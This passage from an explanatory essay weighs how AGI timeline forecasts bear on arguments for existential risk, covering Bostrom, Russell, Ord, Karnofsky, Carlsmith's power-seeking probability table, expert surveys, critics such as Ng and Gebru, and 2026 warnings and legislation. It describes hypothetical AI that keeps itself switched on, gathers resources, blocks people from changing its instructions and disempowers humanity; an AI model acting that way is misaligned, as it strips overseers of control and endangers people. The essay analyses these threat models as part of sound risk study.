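Son's view of what superintelligence will bring is less settled. In his letter to shareholders in June 2026, he wrote that it would not replace people and would be "a tool, a colleague, and a partner". Three weeks later, he told a conference that by 2040 there would be 100 trillion AI agents making their own decisions and that the age of humans as the highest form of life would end, "for better or for worse". In October he warned that superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous" (Constantin, 2026, *SoftBank's Masayoshi Son says superintelligence in the wrong hands could be "super dangerous"*). He had also called the singularity "super dangerous" in 2016, when he thought it was thirty years away.

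## How those who warn of catastrophe have used the dates

Son mentions the dangers of superintelligence while investing in it. Other people have used the same forecasts to argue that the world should prepare for a disaster. Their argument has four steps:

1. There is a substantial chance that people will build AGI this century.
2. AGI could be disastrous for humanity, and the damage could be permanent.
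3. Learning how to make it safe, and persuading every developer to do so, could take decades.
4. The work should therefore start now.

Kurzweil's followers care about the year AGI arrives because they hope to live until then, but this argument for reducing the risk of catastrophe depends only on the probability that it arrives. Suppose AGI has a 50% chance of arriving by 2100 and, if it arrives, a 10% chance of killing everyone. A research programme that cut the 10% to 9.9% would lower the total risk from 5% to 4.95%. For eight billion people, that is equivalent to saving four million lives. If AGI had only a 25% chance of arriving, the figure would still be two million. The calculation is the same whether AGI is more likely to come in the 2040s or the 2080s.

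Dates affect whether the work has to start now. If safety research takes 30 years and AGI can't arrive before 2090, researchers could wait until 2060. A 30-year programme begun in 2014 would finish in 2044, and one begun ten years later would finish in 2054. The delay would matter most if AGI arrived between those years. The median respondent to Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a 50% chance that machines could do most jobs by 2040 and a 90% chance by 2075. A straight line between those points gives about an 11% chance of such machines arriving between 2044 and 2054. Somebody with a median of 2060 could easily give that decade a similar chance. Forecasts can therefore be decades apart and still support an early start, as long as they give AGI a fair chance of arriving in the next few decades.

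### Bostrom, Russell and Ord

Bostrom made the argument famous in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. The poll was conducted partly for the book, and the invitation told researchers that he would use the results there. As Brundage quotes him in *Taking Superintelligence Seriously*, Bostrom concluded from expert opinion that human-level machine intelligence had "a fairly sizeable chance of being developed by mid-century", might come considerably sooner or much later, and could lead to anything from extremely good outcomes to human extinction. He inferred only that the topic was "worth a closer look", which is about as much as the poll could support.

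Elsewhere in the book, Bostrom called the safe development of AI the "essential task of our age". He based this stronger claim on reasoning about goals. A very intelligent machine could have almost any goal, he argued, and almost any goal is easier to achieve if the machine stays switched on, gathers resources and stops people from changing its instructions. It might also follow those instructions too literally. His colleague Stuart Armstrong imagined a machine told to keep people safe and happy that would seal them in concrete coffins on heroin drips.

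The poll also asked respondents to assume that high-level machine intelligence would exist at some point and to divide 100% among five possible long-run effects on humanity. On average they gave 18% to "extremely bad (existential catastrophe)" and 13% to "on balance bad". The average for existential catastrophe was 24% among people from the AGI conferences and 8% among the most-cited AI authors, so the overall figure is probably higher than a survey of the whole field would have found.

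Müller and Bostrom thought these answers were reason enough to study superintelligence "before it is too late". They also gave an argument that doesn't rely on forecasts. They knew of no compelling reason why AI progress should stop or why superintelligent systems should be good for humanity, so somebody ought to investigate. This is hard to dispute, but it doesn't help decide how much to spend. The first sums were small. Brundage reports that Elon Musk gave $10 million for AI safety research, of which $1.5 million would go towards a centre led by Bostrom.

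Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, made the case with a story in his 2019 book *Human Compatible*. As TIME retells it, a superior alien civilisation emails humanity to warn that it will arrive in 30 to 50 years, and receives an automatic reply that humanity is out of the office. Russell had told an earlier version in a 2014 newspaper article with Stephen Hawking and two other physicists, in which the aliens said only that they would arrive in "a few decades". A vague date would not lead anyone to ignore either message.

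But the comparison overstates the case, because the aliens say they are definitely coming, whereas in 2019 nobody knew whether AGI would ever arrive. A closer comparison would be a message from astronomers who saw an even chance of a visit by about 2060 and couldn't tell whether the visitors would be hostile. Most people would want somebody to look into that, but they might not set aside their other priorities for it.

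Russell expected superintelligent machines in his children's lifetime, which the NZ Herald takes to mean the next 70 or 80 years. He admitted that he was probably wrong, but did not find this reassuring because the machines could also come sooner. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and the next day Leo Szilard worked out how to do it. The example shows that an expert's dismissal doesn't guarantee a long wait. It doesn't show how often sceptics are wrong, and those who doubted Simon's twenty-year forecast were right.

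In *The Precipice* (2020), Toby Ord estimated a 1 in 10 chance that AI with goals in conflict with ours would cause an existential catastrophe within a hundred years. He defined such a catastrophe as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential, which could happen even if people survived. He started from what he took to be the general view of AI experts, that AI able to outperform people at almost every task had about an even chance of arriving within the century. The two figures imply a 1 in 5 chance of catastrophe if such AI arrives, so being certain of its arrival would at most double his estimate.

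### The most important century

In *AI Timelines* (2021), Karnofsky put the chance of transformative AI at more than 10% by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100. These estimates are close to the researchers' survey answers and to the results of Cotra's model. His figure for 2100 is much higher than Davidson's base-rate estimate of 20%, which Karnofsky used mainly to show that an early arrival should not be too surprising.

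Karnofsky used these probabilities in *The "most important century" blog post series* to argue that people alive this century might affect an enormous number of future lives. AI that automates research could restart the feedback between output and ideas, he argued, so that centuries of technological change might happen within a few years. The resulting civilisation could spread through the galaxy and last for a very long time. This argument, like Ord's, depends on the probability for the whole century, and Karnofsky left a one in three chance that nothing of the kind would happen before 2100.

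His advice was more cautious than "start now", because he thought many well-meant actions could make things worse and that it was often hard to tell which. His "Call to Vigilance" asked readers to take steps that were clearly good and otherwise to prepare to act later.

Karnofsky accepted that the people discussing these questions were few, similar to one another and insular. Most of the reports he relied on came from Open Philanthropy, which he helped to run, although it had paid outside experts to review several of them. He refused to wait for a scientific consensus. He argued that if greenhouse gas emissions had begun to rise only recently and climate science did not yet exist, it would be a bad mistake to wait decades for the field to develop before cutting emissions. Even then, though, people could measure the gases and the warming. Nobody has a comparable measurement of the danger from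 AGI, so it is harder to say how drastic a precaution is justified.

### Carlsmith's 5%

*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) divided the argument into six claims about the period up to 2070 and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true. It covers AI that makes plans, understands what it could do with more power, and outperforms the best people at some tasks that bring power, such as science, business strategy or persuasion, even if it can't do physical work such as changing a boiler valve.

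| Claim about the period up to 2070 | Probability | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| Developers can build such systems and afford to | 65% | 65% |
| They have strong incentives to do so | 80% | 52% |
| Systems that won't seek power in unintended ways are much harder to build than ones that would but still look attractive to use | 40% | 21% |
| Some systems in use seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 14% |
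| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Only the 65%, the chance of such systems by 2070, is a timeline estimate. Raising it alone to 95% increases the final figure from about 5% to 7.5%. Raising it to 100% gives 7.9%, and lowering it to 10% gives 0.8%. Doubling the 40% for the difficulty of building safe systems would double the result to about 10%. A reader who doubts the timeline but accepts the other estimates should therefore still be somewhat worried, and even someone who expects AGI next year can worry very little if they think safe systems will be easy to build.

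This calculation probably understates the effect of early dates, because the probabilities are not independent. Carlsmith noted that 50 years is a long time to make progress on safety. If the systems come in ten years, researchers have less time to learn how to control them and governments have less time to respond to early accidents. If somebody raises the timeline probability to 95% and, because of the shorter wait, also raises the two 40% figures to 50% and the chance of trillion-dollar damage to 70%, the result is 12.6%.

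Carlsmith based the 65% on Cotra's model, Metaculus, surveys and his own judgement. In May 2022 he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%. A change to the timeline alone can't explain the increase, so he must also have changed another number or given more weight to routes to catastrophe that the table leaves out. Before that change, he had found that low and high probabilities for the individual claims gave overall estimates from about 1% to about 40%. He warned that even his central figure moved between 1% and 10% with his mood and whatever he had been thinking about. He also said that most of the people he discussed the subject with did so because it worried them.

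He chose 2070 because he and many of his readers could expect to live that long and see whether he was right. He added that the main arguments don't require AI to arrive in any particular period. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023) drops his deadline and requires only that the systems arrive in the "not-too-distant future".

### What researchers said about extinction

AI researchers were answering questions about the risk of an eventual machine takeover long before most of them expected AGI soon. In Michie's 1973 poll, about half the respondents called the risk "negligible", and most of the others called it "substantial".

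The best-known modern figure comes from AI Impacts' 2023 survey. Respondents estimated how likely progress in AI was to lead to "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species" (quoted in Kauk, 2026, *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*). The 1,321 people who answered gave a median of 5% and an average of 16.2%. The middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.

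This question has no deadline, so a researcher who expected AGI in 2150 could give the same answer as one who expected it in 2030. Other respondents saw a version limited to the next hundred years, and their median was also 5%. A third version asked about extinction or disempowerment caused by people's inability to control advanced AI, and its median was 10%. That is inconsistent, because losing control is only one of the ways AI could cause such an outcome. The median reported from the next survey, in December 2024, was 10%. This would be a real rise only if the question used the same wording as a 2023 version with a 5% median, since the third version's median was already 10%.

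Headlines made the result sound simpler and more frightening. *New Scientist* reported in January 2024 that scientists saw a 5% chance of AI making humans extinct. This left out disempowerment, which people could survive, and presented the median of a huge range of answers as a consensus. A March 2023 essay in *The New York Times* by Yuval Noah Harari, Tristan Harris and Aza Raskin did mention disempowerment, but it said that half of more than 700 researchers had put the chance at 10% or more. Only 162 people had answered that question in the 2022 survey.

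Repetition can make such numbers look better supported than they are. Kauk asked 241 language models the 2023 question and got a median of 10%. Their answers varied far less than those of human experts, but 18% of their explanations mentioned surveys, experts or forecasters. A chatbot's estimate may therefore largely repeat what people have already published.

In the Forecasting Research Institute's 2022 tournament, superforecasters put the chance of AGI by 2100 at about 75%, and experts put it at about 85%. But the experts' median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction by then was about 3%, almost eight times the superforecasters' estimate of about 0.4%. Since the two groups already gave similar forecasts for AGI, better forecasts of when it will arrive would do little to settle their disagreement about extinction.

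### Overpopulation on Mars

Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at the Chinese internet company Baidu, gave the most quoted reply to the warnings. In *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, he compared worrying about evil superintelligence with worrying about overpopulation on Mars, where nobody has landed. Higginbotham (2016) reported in *The Google of China Says Robots Will Take Your Job* that Ng repeated the comparison at a conference that March, while warning that robots would take people's jobs. In an interview in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*, Ng placed the Mars problem "hundreds of years from now".

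The most-cited AI authors in Müller and Bostrom's poll gave a median date of 2050 for machines that could do most jobs. If AGI were instead centuries away, Ng would be right that almost anything else deserved attention first. Russell answered Ng in *Human Compatible* that companies were already spending heavily on developing AGI, and that a better comparison would be a plan to move the human race to Mars without considering what people would breathe when they got there.

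Ng's comparison also contains a better argument, which doesn't depend on AGI being centuries away. People who have never seen a Martian city can't do much useful planning for one, and in 2016 nobody knew what AGI would look like. Ng pointed out that most of AI's economic value then came from systems trained on examples that people had labelled. Language models later learned mostly from unlabelled text, so safety work designed around the systems of 2016 could easily have been wasted. Some of it did prove useful, although nobody could have known in advance which part would. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, several of whom worried about advanced AI, trained game-playing programs and simulated robots by asking people which of two short clips showed better behaviour. OpenAI later used a version of this method to train ChatGPT.

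*Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence*, a White House report from October 2016, gave a different reason for not worrying yet. It agreed with most industry experts that general AI was at least decades away. It concluded that fears about superintelligence should have little influence on current policy, because the government should do almost exactly the same things in the near term whether or not the fears were justified. The best preparation for larger problems, it argued, was to deal with existing problems of security, privacy and safety.

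The White House's estimate of "at least decades" is close to what Bostrom believed in 2014. They reached different conclusions from similar dates because they disagreed about whether AGI needs special preparation. The White House was partly right, since a company that can't secure its present systems is unlikely to secure more dangerous ones. But some problems may appear only when a system understands its work better than the people checking it, and fixing today's privacy failures won't teach anybody to supervise such a system. The estimate also looks less reliable now, because some forecasters expect AGI in 2028, only twelve years after the White House made it.

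### The charge of ideology

*The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015), in The New Yorker, reported a complaint from AI researchers that Bostrom's worries distract from nearer problems. Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who studies harms from AI, and the philosopher Émile Torres went further in *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024). TESCREAL stands for seven overlapping movements, including transhumanism, singularitarianism, effective altruism and longtermism, which gives great moral weight to people in the distant future. Gebru and Torres trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics. They argue that the same ideas drive both the people racing to build AGI and many of those who warn that it could end humanity. Both groups, they say, draw money and attention to an imagined machine and away from people harmed by existing systems, such as victims of biased decisions and badly paid workers who label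 data.

The history of an idea can't show that a forecast is false. Most of the researchers in the AI Impacts survey had not thought extensively about the subject, so they are unlikely to belong to a movement, and they still gave human-level machines a good chance of arriving this century. The criticism is more damaging to claims that several independent studies agree. Cotra, Davidson, Roodman and Carlsmith all wrote their reports for Open Philanthropy, which also helped to fund AI Impacts. When their conclusions match, shared assumptions and colleagues may be part of the reason.

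Researchers have tested whether warnings of catastrophe divert attention from AI's immediate harms. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi ran three survey experiments with 10,800 people. Reading about existential risk made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. The experiments measured public concern, however, and funding involves a stricter trade-off, because a foundation can't spend the same money on research into superintelligence and research into biased hiring software.

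The two sides have more in common on policy than this dispute suggests. Gebru and Torres want developers to stop trying to build AGI and instead make systems that have a defined purpose and that engineers can test properly, a policy that someone who feared extinction could also support.

### Planning without a date

Sarma and colleagues at RAND advise governments to treat AGI forecasts as scenarios and ask how to prepare for several of them, instead of planning around a single year. Governments can do this without first deciding which forecast is right, just as military planners prepare for a war over Taiwan without agreeing on how likely it is.

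Some preparations are useful in every scenario. A government that trains experts to evaluate AI systems will be glad of them whether AGI arrives in 2030 or 2050. Other measures should wait for different kinds of evidence:

- **Security rules** should respond to what a system can do before its release, because a model that can help to design a dangerous pathogen is a problem as soon as it exists. Here governments should assume the shorter timelines.
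- **Help for workers** can respond to lost jobs and falling wages, but governments need years to set up programmes such as retraining and better unemployment insurance, so they should begin before the losses appear.
- **Support for research** should continue whatever the forecasts, since stopping and starting is expensive.

Sarma and colleagues also recommend deciding in advance what evidence should make planners reconsider. Two of their examples are AI that can complete several-week software projects on its own and AI that substantially automates more than half of AI research. Either would cast doubt on plans that assume AGI is far off.

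They warn against letting these triggers set off a fixed response. AI has already passed professional exams and other thresholds that once seemed remarkable, without any dramatic change in policy. It can also be unclear whether a system has passed a threshold. In May 2026 METR's reliable measurements stopped at 16 hours, or two working days, but Redwood Research's estimate for software tasks with easily checked results would put the figure at eight working weeks. By that estimate AI had already reached the first trigger, at least for tasks of this kind and at a 50% success rate, but on METR's broader set of tasks nobody could tell. A planner who had promised to act automatically would first have had to settle whether the trigger had been reached.

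Sarma and colleagues don't think the possibility of disaster justifies every precaution. Badly designed rules can protect large companies from smaller rivals, or prevent people from using AI to defend against attacks. Nobody can count the inventions that researchers never pursued because of such rules. Anyone can defend one more safety measure by pointing to a small chance of catastrophe. The example of four million lives at the start of this section has the same weakness, because even a tiny probability produces a large number when multiplied by the world's population.

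### The warnings of autumn 2026

Bostrom and Ord's case would hold even if AGI were a long way off, but several of the warnings in autumn 2026 depend much more on its arriving soon. In September, Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, warning that AI could cause human extinction and that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026) reports this and a personal estimate by Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science. Hubinger put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10%, although he considered current models low-risk.

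Hubinger didn't think current models were very dangerous, so he must have expected much more capable ones within ten years. The chance of extinction from such systems can't be higher than the chance that they arrive. If Ord's implied 1 in 5 is the chance of disaster once they exist, the total exceeds 10% only if they have more than a 50% chance of arriving by 2036. The AI Futures Project's forecasts would easily meet that condition. The LEAP experts' answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039, and someone who accepted that figure would need to think extinction more likely than not once AGI arrived to reach a total above 10%. Carlsmith's original numbers would not give a total that high even if the systems were certain to arrive.

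Earlier dates also change what people who warn of catastrophe ask for. When AGI seemed decades away, a long research programme might have finished in time. People who think AGI may arrive in three years and that safety research takes thirty have reason to ask developers to slow down or stop, because starting the research now would not be enough. That October Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for his work on neural networks, urged staff who care about safety to leave the leading AI companies, in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). According to Brundage, Bengio thought in 2015 that AI research might one day hit a wall of complexity and never reach superintelligence.

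Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar brought the demand to stop into Congress in September, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' 'Superintelligence' Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI* (2026) describes the bill, which would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and create a federal department for AI. It has not become law. In November, Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress.

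A law against superintelligence could make sense even if the technology were fifty years away, since it would impose little burden until somebody was close to building it. The pause, by contrast, would immediately delay useful products and medical research, so its supporters need to show that dangerous systems could arrive soon or that a later pause would come too late. A modest chance of AGI by 2100 could justify a $10 million research grant, but that chance alone is a weak reason to halt an industry in 2026.

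Warnings with near dates are also easier to discredit. If humanity reaches 2036 unharmed, Hubinger will not have been proved wrong, because his published estimate of the chance of extinction was only a little more than 10%. But if AGI still seems distant by then, many people will remember the warnings as another failed prediction. They may pay less attention to the argument about the rest of the century, even though it never depended on AGI arriving by 2036.
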